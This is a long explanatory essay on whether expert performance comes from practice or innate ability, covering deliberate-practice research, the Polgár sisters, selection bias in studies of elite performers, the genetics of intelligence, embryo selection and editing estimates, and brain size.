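Almost everyone at the top of a demanding field has practised for years. Ramanujan worked at mathematics for most of a decade before he wrote to Hardy, and S.F. needed 264 sessions to reach a memory span of 82 digits. If practice is what separates such people from everyone else, many others with fairly ordinary brains could match them through training. But if the difference is starting ability, their achievements reflect how much brains vary, and the same training would leave most people well short.

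### The 10,000-hour rule

Anders Ericsson, who had trained S.F., became the best-known advocate of practice. In 1993 he, Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer proposed that expert performance largely reflects how much deliberate practice a person has done. They defined this as structured activity created specifically to improve performance, so playing a favourite piece for pleasure doesn't count. They asked musicians to estimate their weekly practice for every year of their careers. According to *Deliberate Practice and Performance* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014), the best violinists had averaged more than 10,000 hours of practice by the age of 20, the good ones about 7,800 and the least accomplished about 4,600.

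Ericsson and his colleagues wrote that their theory gave a "sufficient account" of why exceptional performance is rare, without relying on talent being scarce. In *Expert Performance* (1994), Ericsson and Charness added that practised people can get around basic limits on working memory, as S.F. had done. In 2008 the journalist Malcolm Gladwell turned the violinists' average into the "10,000-hour rule", the idea that this much practice makes a person an expert.

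The 1993 study doesn't support that rule. The 10,000 hours were an average, so some of the best violinists had probably practised less. The violinists were also students rather than world-class performers, as Brooke Macnamara points out in Scientific American's *Here's how much practice you need to become the best*. The study also couldn't show that practice caused the differences between the groups. The psychologist Robert Sternberg objected that people give up what they do badly, so more hours of practice may partly be a sign of ability. A child who improves quickly gets more praise and better teachers, and has more reason to continue.

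### What a quarter of the variance means

Macnamara and colleagues combined the results of 88 studies with 11,135 participants. In nearly all of them, people who had practised more performed better. The average correlation was 0.35, and squaring a correlation gives the share of the variance in performance that practice accounts for, here 12%. The share varied greatly between fields:

| Field | Correlation with practice | Variance explained |
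|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.51 | 26% |
| Music | 0.46 | 21% |
| Sports | 0.42 | 18% |
| Education | 0.21 | 4% |
| Professions | 0.05 | Less than 1% |

A correlation of 0.51 between practice and performance is substantial. If both follow normal curves, about two-thirds of players who practise more than the median will also play better than the median, compared with half if practice made no difference. But among players who had all practised equally, performance would still be spread 86% as widely as among all players, since √(1 − 0.51²) is 0.86.

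Practice explained more of the variation in performance in predictable activities such as running (24%) than in unpredictable ones such as handling an emergency in an aircraft (4%). The figure for professions is the least reliable, because it comes from only seven results and 321 people.

The other 74% of the variance in games includes the effects of teaching, starting age and motivation as well as talent, along with errors in measuring practice and skill. If 10% of the variation in each measure is error, the true share explained by practice is 0.26 / (0.9 × 0.9), or 32%. David Hambrick, one of Macnamara's co-authors, had already reanalysed studies of chess and music with other colleagues and put the share at about a third after allowing for such errors. In a passage quoted by The Psychologist, they wrote that this was not "all, nearly all, or even most" of the variance.

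Relying on people's memories of their practice is another problem. Studies that interviewed people about their past practice found that practice explained 20% of the variance in performance, while studies that used diaries or computer logs found only 5%. Logs should be more accurate than memories, so successful people may exaggerate how much they practiced. But the two groups of studies may also have covered different activities, which would make the comparison unfair.

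Ericsson's main reply was that his critics had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, which he defined as individual training on tasks chosen by a teacher, with a clear goal and immediate feedback. In *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016), he objected that a later analysis, Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick's *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (2016), used the term much more broadly. Ericsson and Harwell defended the original definition again in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (2019).

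He had a point, because the 2014 analysis included any activity "interpretable as deliberate practice", and counting hours of badly planned study would weaken the correlation. But the 1993 claim was also about accumulated hours, and it relied on musicians' estimates of how long they had practised alone. Under a much stricter definition, few studies would provide evidence for or against the theory.

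A more basic problem is that the share of variance that practice explains depends on who is in the sample. If a chess school gave each of 100 pupils exactly 5,000 hours of training, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though they would all be beginners without it. If the sample also included 100 people who had never played, practice would explain most of the differences in the combined group. The 26% therefore applies to the players researchers studied, and practice could still account for nearly all of the difference in skill between a beginner and a master.

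### Chess masters with 3,000 hours and 23,000

Chess ratings run from about 1,000 for beginners and 1,600 for average club players to 2,500 or more for grandmasters, according to ChessBase's *Do Chess Players and Scientists Need Intelligence?*. Macnamara and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli, in which players at master level had done from just over 3,000 to more than 23,000 hours of deliberate practice, or about three to 22 years at 20 hours a week.

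Every master in the study took thousands of hours of work to reach that level, but one player needed at most about an eighth as many hours as another. The full range must be wider, because the study leaves out everyone who practised for 10,000 hours and gave up before becoming a master.

General intelligence explains a small part of the difference. In *Hungarian Education III* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander puts the correlation between IQ and chess ability at about 0.24, or 6% of the variance. *It Takes More Than Practice and Experience* reports that measures of intelligence still helped predict chess ratings after accounting for practice. Intelligence may also make practice more effective. Nemanja Vaci and colleagues followed 90 Austrian players over their careers and found that the more intelligent ones gained more from the same amount of practice.

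Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, took an IQ test for the magazine *Der Spiegel* and scored 135. About one person in 100 scores that high, or some 80 million people worldwide, so a high IQ can't be what set him apart. If he had a large natural advantage, most of it must have been in something IQ tests don't measure, such as a memory for chess positions or an appetite for studying them.

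### The Polgár sisters

László Polgár, a Hungarian teacher, believed that the right upbringing could make any healthy child a genius. Before he had children, he announced this and married a woman willing to test the idea with him. They taught their three daughters at home and trained them in chess from early childhood. The daughters became the first-, second- and sixth-ranked women in the world. Susan, the eldest, became a grandmaster at 21, and Judit, the youngest, at 15, then the youngest grandmaster of either sex, according to Chess Daily News.

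This is better evidence than the usual story of a prodigy, because the prediction came first. A reader of Alexander's essay objected that many other parents may have tried the same thing and failed unnoticed. Alexander replied that few parents go to such lengths, and that Polgár had succeeded three times out of three. But the sisters shared their parents' genes as well as the training, so they aren't three independent tests. Adopted children would have been a much better test.

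The sisters' results also count against the idea that practice is enough. *Does high-level intellectual performance depend on practice alone?* (Howard, 2011) found that differences in practice couldn't account for the differences in strength between them. Only Judit reached the world's top ten. The other two peaked at about the same level as many players who had entered international chess around the same time and practised far less. Being among the best women is also less exceptional than being among the best players overall, because far fewer women compete.

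The reported amounts of training don't quite agree. Alexander gives 48 hours a week and 50,000 hours by adulthood, but a child who started at four and trained 48 hours a week would have done about 35,000 hours by 18. Both totals are well above that of the most practised master in Gobet and Campitelli's study.

The Polgárs show that intensive early training can take several children from one family to a level that very few people reach, but we can't tell from their case what the same training would do for an average child, or how far the three sisters would have got with a fifth of it.

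### Are prodigies and champions different people?

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, a review published in *Science* in December 2025, challenged both the case for early practice and the assumption that the most able people stand out as children. Güllich, Barth and colleagues, including Hambrick and Macnamara, combined 19 datasets on 34,839 top adult performers, such as Olympic athletes, Nobel laureates, chess players and opera composers.

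They concluded that top young performers and top adult performers are nearly 90% different people. Among athletes, 82% of junior internationals never competed internationally as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not done so as juniors. The world's top ten chess players under 14 and the top ten adults were also nearly 90% different people.

The measure makes the overlap look smaller than most readers would expect. The formula that Güllich and colleagues use amounts to

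overlap = people on both lists / people on either list

If a top-ten list of young performers and a top-ten list of adults share two names, they contain 18 different people between them. The overlap is 2/18, or 11%, so the lists are 89% different, even though one in five of the young stars reached the adult top ten.

One in five is an extraordinary success rate. Suppose 10,000 children play serious chess, and the ten best at 14 have no better chance than the rest of becoming one of the ten best adults. The expected number of names on both lists is

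10 × 10 / 10,000 = 0.01

One shared name would be 100 times as many as expected by chance, but 95% of the names on each list would still be different.

The same arithmetic applies to sport. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge that junior internationals have about 49 times the odds of other young athletes of competing internationally as adults. Suppose 1,000 of a country's 100,000 young athletes are junior internationals, and 18% of them, or 180, compete internationally as adults. Each of the other 99,000 would then have a chance of about 0.44%, which would still produce about 440 adult internationals. Only 29% of the adult internationals would be former junior internationals, almost exactly the share the review found, even though each junior international had about 40 times the chance of anyone else.

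In the review's most dramatic but least informative comparison, children in the top 1% of cognitive ability and adults in the top 5% of earners were 99% different people. Because the groups are such unequal sizes, they would be 80% different even if all of those children became top earners. The link with salary does look weak, since chance alone would give just over 99%, but salary isn't a measure of skill.

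### Slower starts among the very best

The review's more surprising result is how the very best adults differed from those just below them. World-class athletes started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and improved more slowly when young. They also practised other sports more, typically two over nine years. Nobel laureates had a lower citation ranking early in their careers than nominees who didn't win. Operas were more successful when their composers had written more works in other genres and fewer in the same one. Most of these differences were around half a standard deviation.

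Güllich and colleagues suggest three explanations. People who try several fields are more likely to find the one that suits them best, they may become better at learning, and they run less risk of burnout or injury. If specialising early did lower a person's eventual peak, Ericsson's advice to start young and practise as much as possible would be wrong for the people with the most potential.

The chess evidence for this is very thin. It comes from comparing 15 players who had ranked in the world's top three with nine who had ranked fourth to tenth. At 14, the top-three players were rated 62 Elo points below the others, which gives an expected score of 41% against them, but they later peaked 48 points higher. They also tended to become grandmasters later, by about 0.56 standard deviations. With so few players, the margin of error on that figure is about 0.8 standard deviations either way,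 so the difference could easily be chance.

The review lists the former world chess champion Viswanathan Anand among those who were unremarkable in their youth. But a reader of The Common Reader pointed out that he was in India's national team at 15 and national champion at 16. He was a slow starter only compared with a few other world-class players.

### How selection can reverse a relationship

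In a short note in 2025, the behavioural geneticist Michel Nivard argued that the negative relationship between early and adult performance among the elite was "the mechanical consequence of selection". He agreed that the two are positively related in the population, and attributed the reversal to how people get into the elite, according to Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias*.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A chess federation grades 100 players from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong), once at the age of 14 and again as adults:

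| | Adult grade 1 | Adult grade 2 | Adult grade 3 | Average adult grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 1 at 14 | 20 | 10 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Grade 2 at 14 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Grade 3 at 14 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 2.5 |

Players who were stronger at 14 tend to be stronger adults. Suppose the federation funds only players whose grades at 14 and as adults add up to at least 5, and a researcher studies only those players. Forty qualify. The ten who had a grade of 2 at 14 all have an adult grade of 3, because they needed it to qualify. The 30 who had a grade of 3 at 14 needed only an adult grade of 2. Ten of them have a 2 and the other 20 have a 3, so their average is 2.7. In this group, the weaker children became stronger adults on average, even though early strength didn't make anyone a weaker adult.

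Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox, or collider bias. Downey, in *Berkson Goes to College*, gives an example based on a survey of 8,984 young Americans. Those with high mathematics scores tend to have high verbal scores too, but the relationship is negative among students at an elite university, because a student who is weaker in one subject usually needs to be stronger in the other to get in. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, mention studies of professional basketball in which taller players did no better than shorter ones, or even slightly worse. The shorter players do as well because they had to be exceptionally good to become professionals at all.

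Selection can mislead researchers about practice in the same way. Bilalić (2007) describes a study of 57 young chess players in which practice mattered most but intelligence also helped. Among the 23 best, intelligence no longer helped. If anything, the brighter children played worse, because they had practised less. We would expect this if children can get into the elite through either quick learning or hard work.

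### Does this explain the late bloomers?

Nivard's argument is statistically correct, but it doesn't necessarily apply to every comparison in the review. In the invented federation, the relationship between the two grades reverses only because both affect who gets funded. If the researcher had studied everyone with an adult grade of 2 or 3, whatever their grade at 14, the relationship would have stayed positive. Those with an adult grade of 2 averaged 2.0 at 14, and those with a 3 averaged 2.5. Güllich and colleagues chose their chess players by adult ranking alone, so chance is a better explanation of their chess result than collider bias.

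For athletes, selection is a more plausible explanation. Early success brings a place in a training programme, which may keep a teenager with modest long-term prospects in the sport long enough to reach national level. A late starter with the same prospects gets no such help and is more likely to quit, so the late starters who stay until adulthood will mostly be those who are improving fast. The national-class group would then include many early stars, and late starters would be more common in the world-class group, even if starting early helped everyone.

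*Studying the Best Can Mislead* develops this objection with simulations and data on chess players and athletes over time. It concludes that selection alone can weaken or reverse the apparent effect of an early advantage, and that the result depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

In the review, Güllich and colleagues answered two related objections: restriction of range (the people in a group are too similar for a relationship to show up) and regression to the mean (extreme results tend to be followed by less extreme ones). They argued that neither could explain why the relationship became negative. They are probably right about both, but their answer doesn't address selection that depends on both early and adult performance, which can make a positive relationship negative.

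The review shows that many of the best adult performers were not the best as children, which is useful for anyone choosing pupils for a training programme. It doesn't show that early success or early specialisation holds people back, and Rutgers' *What Happens to Early Youth Sport Stars?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion. Güllich and colleagues nevertheless advise coaches to replace some specialised practice with practice in other fields. The advice may be good, but testing it would require following young people with similar ability and opportunities who trained in different ways, including those who dropped out.

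### Hours and learning speed

The evidence best supports the view that everyone needs a great deal of practice, but people differ widely in how much they gain from each hour. Practice accounts for most of the difference in skill between a beginner and a chess master. Among people who have already practised seriously, hours of practice explain perhaps a quarter to a third of the differences in skill in chess and music. The rest comes from learning speed, teaching, motivation and luck. These studies can't separate inborn differences from the effects of early experience.

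How much practice contributes also depends on the task. S.F. began with an ordinary memory, so his digit span mainly reflects training. Nobody has trained ordinary adults to anything near Carlsen's level in chess. His rating reflects many years of practice by someone who learns chess exceptionally fast, and the average person would probably fall far short of it after the same training.

To measure differences in learning directly, researchers would have to give the same training to people who hadn't chosen it. The closest study to this is David Barner's abacus trial, in which the children who began with better spatial memory gained the most.

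## How far could human genes raise intelligence?

Genes explain part of what practice does not. Thousands of genetic variants each slightly affect how well a person does on mental tests, and nobody has ever inherited all the favourable ones. By a simple calculation, someone who did would be more than 100 standard deviations (SDs) above the average, while the highest scorer alive today should be about 6.3 SDs above it. The arithmetic is right, but nobody has tested its assumptions in people. The methods that companies now sell to parents would add a few IQ points.

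### What heritability measures

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variance, in a particular population, that goes with genetic differences between people. Researchers often estimate it from twins. Identical twins share essentially all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of the variants on which people differ, but both kinds usually grow up together. If identical twins are more alike, the extra resemblance should come from the extra shared genes. Doubling it gives the estimate:

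heritability ≈ 2 × (correlation of identical twins − correlation of fraternal twins)

In a British sample reproduced in *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits*, general cognitive ability correlated at 0.67 between identical twins and 0.43 between fraternal twins. Doubling the difference gives a heritability estimate of 0.48. The same calculation for five other samples, from the United States, Australia and the Netherlands, gives between 0.42 and 0.70. Adoption studies also support a large genetic share. Identical twins who grew up apart correlate at 0.77, though only 87 pairs took part, while unrelated children who grew up in the same home correlate at 0.05.

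A heritability of 0.5 means that genetic differences account for half the variation in IQ within the group studied, not half of any one person's IQ. Better conditions can still raise IQ. Scores on some tests rose by about 30 points over the 20th century, much too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Height is at least as heritable, yet Europeans' average height rose by almost two standard deviations as their diet and health improved. Estimates of IQ's heritability tend to be much lower where some children grow up in poverty or without schooling.

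### Predicting ability from DNA

Twin studies don't identify the variants involved. To find them, researchers compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people at places where people commonly differ, and estimate how test scores change with each copy of a variant. A polygenic score adds up those estimates for one person:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Here x₁ is the number of copies of the first variant (0, 1 or 2) and β₁ is its estimated effect, and so on through the genome.

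In *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’*, Lin and Plomin (2025) applied such a score to 10,000 British children. It predicted almost nothing in infancy but accounted for 12% of the variance in cognitive ability by early adulthood, and for 15% of the variance in a factor common to all the ages tested. A widely used score from 2018, based on about 270,000 people, predicts about 5% of the variance in adults, according to the journal version of the study. A newer commercial score explains 16.4% of the variance in unrelated British adults' results on a 13-question reasoning test. The company keeps its method secret, so outsiders can't rebuild the score to check this figure.

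Between siblings, the commercial score's effect is 88% as large, which corresponds to about 12.6% of the variance. Comparisons of unrelated people also pick up influences other than their own genes; parents with favourable variants may, for example, give their children more books. Siblings have the same parents and inherit their variants from them at random, so differences between siblings are much better evidence that the variants matter. Correcting for measurement error in such a short test would raise the sibling figure to about 21%. Nucleus Genomics, an American company that scores embryos, says its own model explains about 19% of the variance within families, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*.

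These are good results for the field. The Infinitesimal's *Genomic prediction of IQ is modern snake oil* cites an analysis of 813 traits in which the average polygenic score explained only 1.6% of the variance. But even a score that explains 16.4% of the variance in IQ predicts one person's IQ poorly. If that score is all we know about someone, it reduces the SD of their likely IQ only from 15 points to 13.7.

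More data on common variants can't close the whole gap with twin studies, because all common variants together account for about 23% of the variance in the intelligence data used by *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates*. Including rare variants raises the figure to perhaps 33–40%. Poor tests probably explain some of the remaining gap, and twin studies may overestimate heritability.

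### Do the most intelligent people have different genes?

Two large studies suggest that exceptional people do not owe their ability to rare genes of their own. If they did, genetic scores based on ordinary people would be a poor guide to them. In one of the studies, *Thinking Positively* (2015), Shakeshaft and colleagues identified 360,000 pairs of brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins among 3 million Swedish conscripts. They concluded that the same genetic and environmental factors account for both high intelligence scores, roughly the top 5%, and differences within the normal range.

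The top 5% starts at an IQ of only about 125. Zabaneh and colleagues studied a much more selective group in *A genome-wide association study for extremely high intelligence* (2018), comparing 1,238 people from about the top 3 in 10,000 with 8,172 from the general population. They gave the first group's average IQ as about 170, but people at that rank average about 155. The genetic correlation between extreme and ordinary intelligence was 0.86, where 1 would mean the same variants matter in the same proportions. Three variants in one gene seemed to be linked to extremely high intelligence, but studies of the normal range didn't find that link.

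The most able 3 in 10,000 people therefore seem to have mostly the same kinds of variants as everyone else, in a luckier combination. Nobody can run such a study on people six standard deviations above average, because there are too few of them.

### Hsu's hundred standard deviations

Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, used this picture to argue in 2014 that human genes could produce someone far more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. The simplest version of his argument assumes that ability depends on N independent variants, that their effects are equal and add up, and that each variant is present in half of all copies of the genome. Everyone has two copies, so a person's genes are like 2N coin tosses in which heads is the favourable result.

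The average person gets N heads, with an SD of √(2N × ½ × ½), or √(N/2). A person with every favourable variant has 2N heads, which is N more than average. Dividing by the SD gives the distance in genetic SDs:

N / √(N/2) = √(2N)

Hsu thinks N is about 10,000. The average person would then have 10,000 favourable copies out of 20,000, with an SD of about 71, and a person with all 20,000 would be 141 SDs above average. Hsu uses the rougher formula √N, which gives 100 SDs. He converts this into an IQ of more than 1,000 in his Nautilus article *Super-Intelligent Humans Are Coming*.

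The number is so large because people inherit nearly equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable copies across thousands of variants. A person six genetic SDs above average has only about 424 more favourable copies than average, or 52% of the total instead of 50%. The chance of inheriting all 20,000 favourable copies naturally is about 1 in 10⁶⁰²⁰.

Hsu himself doesn't take the IQ of 1,000 literally, and doubts that scores have any meaning in that range. An IQ score reflects a person's rank in the population, and the highest rank corresponds to an IQ of about 195. The 141 SDs are also genetic SDs, which are smaller than ordinary SDs. If heritability is 0.5, one genetic SD is 15 × √0.5, or 10.6 IQ points. The total is lower still if genetic effects are unequal. If their sizes follow an exponential curve, with many small effects and a few larger ones, it falls from 141 SDs to 100.

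N is uncertain too. Hsu estimated it by comparing the DNA of several thousand people, and found that a difference of one SD was associated with about 40 variants. But the random error in that estimate was larger, between 50 and 100 variants.

Hsu's weaker claim is that such a person's ability, whatever we call it, would far exceed the highest among the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. The best of 100 billion should be about 6.7 SDs above average, so this claim requires far fewer than 141 SDs. Even if only 100 variants mattered, √(2N) would be 14 genetic SDs, or about ten ordinary ones. The weaker claim could therefore hold even if the estimate of N is far off, but it still assumes that favourable variants are far from universal and that their effects keep adding up.

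### Why harmful variants persist

Intelligence presumably helped our ancestors survive, so natural selection should have been removing variants that lower it. Such variants persist partly because new copying errors replace them as fast as selection removes them, which is called mutation–selection balance.

Suppose that in each generation an error damages a working copy of a gene with probability μ, and that carrying a damaged copy reduces a person's number of children by a fraction s. If q is the proportion of copies that are damaged, mutation adds about μ to it each generation and selection removes about sq. The two balance when

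q ≈ μ / s

With μ at 1 in 100,000 and s at 1%, one copy in 1,000 is damaged. If 5,000 genes affect the brain in this way, the average person carries ten damaged copies. Some people have five and others fifteen, so people still differ even though selection never stops. Less harmful variants are more common because selection removes them more slowly.

Hsu's data fit this explanation, though the sample was small. For most of the variants linked to height and cognitive ability, one version was uncommon, and that version tended to lower the trait. But such a version can also persist because it is beneficial in some other way, or because its effect is too small for selection to remove it. Replacing a version that is simply an error should be harmless, but replacing one with a hidden benefit would lose that benefit.

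There is also less room for improvement if harmful variants are rare. *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* includes an example with 10,000 variants, in which the harmful version of each has a frequency of 10%. The average person carries 1,000 harmful versions, and someone three SDs above average carries 900. Removing all 1,000 would therefore raise ability by about 30 SDs, less than a third of Hsu's headline figure. At a frequency of 1%, the average person would carry 100, with an SD of ten, so removing them all would add only ten genetic SDs. That is about seven ordinary SDs if heritability is 0.5, which is barely above the best of 100 billion people. Real variants are a mix of common and rare, so the true figure is probably higher, but Hsu's conclusion depends more on how common the harmful versions are than on their exact number.

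### Would the effects keep adding up?

Hsu has good reasons to think that most genetic effects on intelligence are additive. Relatives' intelligence scores are similar roughly in proportion to the genes they share. Dairy farmers successfully predict milk yield using scores that simply add up the effects of variants. Theory also supports this view, because sex breaks up combinations of genes in every generation, so selection mostly favours variants that are useful by themselves. And if two variants are rare, few people have both, so any interaction between them hardly affects the differences between people.

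These arguments concern people who already exist. Effects can add up almost perfectly across the human range and still level off beyond it. Suppose a person's genes put them x SDs above average on an additive scale, but their actual advantage is

20 × (1 − e^(−x/20))

Someone with x = 3 would be 2.8 SDs above average instead of 3, a difference that would be hard to detect. Someone with x = 100 would be 19.9 SDs above average instead of 100. Space, energy and the speed of nerve signals might well impose such a ceiling, but no study of ordinary people can show where it would be.

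Selective breeding is the best evidence for Hsu's view, because it has pushed traits far outside their original range. After more than 100 generations of selecting maize for oil content, starting near the end of the 19th century, the strains with the most and the least oil differed by about 32 SDs of the original population. The geneticist James Crow saw no sign that useful variation was running out. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm chickens lay almost one a day. *How to Make Superbabies*, a 2025 essay by the co-founder of a gene-editing company, says modern chickens are also about 40 SDs heavier than their wild ancestors. Most of that increase came from combining existing variants, as Hsu proposes for humans, rather than from new mutations.

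A trait can therefore move much further than the best natural example suggests. But the maize figure of 32 SDs is the distance between two strains bred in opposite directions, so neither moved that far. A large number of SDs can also be a modest change in real units. If wild chickens' weights had an SD of 10% of the average, a 40-SD increase would make the birds five times as heavy. Nobody knows what 40 SDs of intelligence would amount to, because IQ has no unit comparable to the kilogram.

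Breeders also worked slowly, and in every generation they discarded the plants and animals that did badly. A hundred human generations would take about 2,500 years. Even with this slow selection, modern chickens are not especially healthy. The essay attributes this to breeders caring about health only as far as it affects productivity. That is probably part of the reason, but it also means we can't tell from chickens whether such large changes are possible without harm.

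Evidence from breeding makes Hsu's weaker claim plausible, since that claim requires a gain of only about seven SDs. It gives much less support for a gain of 100 SDs, because intelligence depends on many parts of the brain working together and nobody seems to have bred any animal for intelligence on this scale.

### Choosing the best of ten embryos

Some parents already use polygenic scores to choose among embryos created by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Embryo testing isn't new. Porneso (2026) explains in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that genetic tests can reliably detect an extra chromosome or screen for diseases caused by a mutation in a single gene, such as sickle cell anaemia. A test for intelligence instead has to estimate thousands of small genetic effects.

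The gain is easy to calculate. The best of ten random draws from a normal curve is on average 1.54 SDs above the middle. Embryos of the same parents have only half the genetic variance of the whole population, so if a score explains a share R² of the variance in IQ, measured by comparing siblings, the expected gain in IQ points is

15 × 1.54 × √(R²/2)

| Variance the score explains | Expected gain from the best of ten |
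|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 points |
| 12.6% | 5.8 points |
| 19% | 7.1 points |
| 33% | 9.4 points |

The first row makes the 2018 score look better than it is, because its 5% comes from unrelated people. Hsu predicted in Nautilus that choosing among about ten embryos could add 15 points or more. By this formula, a score would have to explain 84% of the variance to add 15 points, which is more than any of the twin samples above would allow.

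More embryos don't help much. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates gains of about 2 points with two embryos, 6 with ten, 10.5 with 100 and 12 with 500. Parents rarely have even ten good embryos, and the top-ranked one may not lead to a birth. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* estimates that a predictor from another company, Herasight, adds six to nine points. A score that explained 20% of the variance would add about that much with five to twenty embryos.

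Nucleus's founder, Kian Sadeghi, claimed in 2026 that its model could improve an embryo's IQ by up to 14 points. That figure is misleading because it is the expected gap between the best and worst of ten embryos, and parents who didn't use the test would get an average embryo. Radar Digital reports that the company itself estimates a gain of 7.2 points over an average embryo, which agrees with the formula.

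Even 7.2 may be too high. InfoVaticana's *Nucleus, la empresa de embriones respaldada por el fondo de Thiel* (2026) reports the computational biologist Lior Pachter's objection that Nucleus's calculation assumes people choose partners without regard to traits related to intelligence. But couples tend to be similar in such traits. This increases the differences between families, so differences between siblings account for less than half of the total genetic variance. If partners' scores correlated at 0.2, that share would fall from 50% to 40% and the gain from 7.2 points to 6.4. Pachter is right about the assumption, but a correction of that size would leave most of the gain.

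The average gain is modest, and the outcome for each child is also very uncertain. With a score that explains 19% of the variance, the higher-scoring of two siblings would have the higher IQ only about 64% of the time. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, an American self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus hadn't shown that it could accurately identify the embryo with the highest future IQ, and the company said it would appeal. All these gains are estimates from models, and nobody has yet compared the adult IQs of people selected as embryos in this way with those of other people.

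### Five hundred edits

Unlike choosing among embryos, editing could in principle produce a combination of genes that none of them has. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates that 500 edits would raise an embryo's expected IQ by about 50 points, or a tenth of a point per edit. An average embryo would then have an expected IQ of 150, which about 1 person in 2,300 reaches naturally.

The essay also claims that if researchers had a million genomes with matching IQ scores, 300 edits could give someone a greater predisposition to genius than anyone in history. Surpassing the best of 100 billion people would take a gain of about 100 IQ points, or an average of a third of a point per edit. More data would help researchers find the variants with the largest effects, but it wouldn't increase those effects.

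The main statistical objection is that a variant can predict ability without affecting it. People inherit long stretches of DNA in one piece, so a variant with no effect can mark a nearby one that matters. The marker works just as well in a polygenic score, but editing it would do nothing. Suppose five neighbouring variants almost always occur together and only one has an effect. An editor who picks one of the five at random gets, on average, a fifth of the gain from editing the right one. Fine-mapping, which the essay's forecast relies on, narrows down the candidates, but many cases remain uncertain.

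Studies also tend to overestimate the effects of the variants that look best, a problem called the winner's curse. Suppose 10,000 variants each add 0.1 IQ points, and a study's estimates have a random error with an SD of 0.1. Someone who edits only the variants with estimates above 0.2 will choose about 1,600 of them, with an average estimate of 0.25. Their real effect is still 0.1 each, so the edits would achieve 40% of the predicted gain.

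Some of the estimated effect comes from the family rather than the child's own genes. Editing an embryo doesn't change its parents' genes or the home they provide, so only the part of the effect that remains when siblings are compared applies to editing. That part is about 88% for the best-documented score.

These errors multiply. If half of the 500 edits changed the right variant, their real effects were two-thirds of the estimates, and 88% of each effect was direct, the gain would be about 15 points instead of 50. Careful forecasts already allow for some of these errors, so 15 isn't a better prediction than 50. But the predicted gain depends heavily on corrections that nobody has tested by editing an embryo for intelligence.

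The technology isn't ready either. According to the essay, current methods allow perhaps five edits in the day or so after fertilisation, before the embryo's cells begin to divide. Making hundreds of edits would require editing stem cells, checking them and then turning them into an embryo. The essay's optimism is based on a method published in December 2023, which still has to be shown to work as well in primates as the early results suggest.

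Side effects on other traits are harder to predict. The evidence from ordinary people is fairly reassuring. American children with higher polygenic scores for cognitive ability have fewer symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), fewer sleep problems, and no more autistic traits than other children. But some variants that increase the risk of autoimmune disease also protected people against plagues, and a study conducted between epidemics would not detect that benefit. People with high scores also have only slightly more of the favourable variants than average, so studying them can't show what changing hundreds at once would do. The essay therefore recommends that the first edited children stay roughly within the natural human range, although most of the gain that Hsu describes lies outside it.

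## What limits does the brain's biology set?

Even someone with every favourable genetic variant would have a brain that has to fit inside a skull, run on food and send its signals along nerve fibres. Some of these limits hold for any human body, while others reflect problems, such as scarce food and dangerous births, that mattered far more to our ancestors than to most people today.

### Bigger brains, slightly higher scores

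People with larger brains tend to do slightly better on intelligence tests. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined results from 194 samples with more than 26,000 people. In healthy people, brain volume and IQ correlated at 0.24, or 0.29 after correcting for samples whose members were unusually alike. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a person whose brain is one standard deviation larger than average should score 3.6 points above average, or 4.4 using the corrected correlation.

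Some earlier estimates were higher. The first study to compare IQ with brain volume from MRI scans in healthy men, published in 1991, found a correlation of 0.51, but it included only 20 men. A 2017 meta-analysis estimated a correlation of about 0.40 when intelligence was measured with the best tests. Pietschnig and colleagues tried 432 reasonable ways of choosing and analysing the data and got correlations from 0.10 to 0.37. They also found that reported correlations had shrunk over the years and tended to be larger in published results than in unpublished ones. The UK Biobank, a large British health study, avoids most of these problems because it tested 18,426 people in a single project. Its correlation was 0.276, according to *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, so the true figure is probably between 0.2 and 0.3.

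The correlation between brain size and IQ, 0.24, is far too weak to explain exceptional people. If it holds at the extremes, the highest scorer alive, at 6.3 standard deviations (SDs) above average in IQ, should have a brain only 1.5 SDs larger than average (0.24 × 6.3). About one person in 15 has a brain at least that large. Men's brains are also larger than women's on average, but the sexes differ very little, if at all, in average intelligence.

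The correlation also does not show that a larger brain causes higher intelligence, since good nutrition in childhood, for example, might increase both. In *Cerebral cortical structures linked to intelligence*, Chou, Fiecas and colleagues (2025) used genetic variants in 11,289 people as a natural experiment. They concluded that a larger surface area in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and working memory, raises intelligence. Their method assumes that the variants affect intelligence only through that surface area, which is hard to guarantee because most variants have several effects.

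### Einstein's brain

Anatomists have studied the brains of dead geniuses since 1855, when Rudolph Wagner obtained the brain of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss. According to Scientific American's *The Quest for Genius in Einstein's Brain*, Wagner gathered measurements of 964 brains and found that neither weight nor folding matched intellect. A manual labourer had a huge brain, as did the naturalist Georges Cuvier, and a washerwoman's brain had an intricate pattern of grooves, as Gauss's did.

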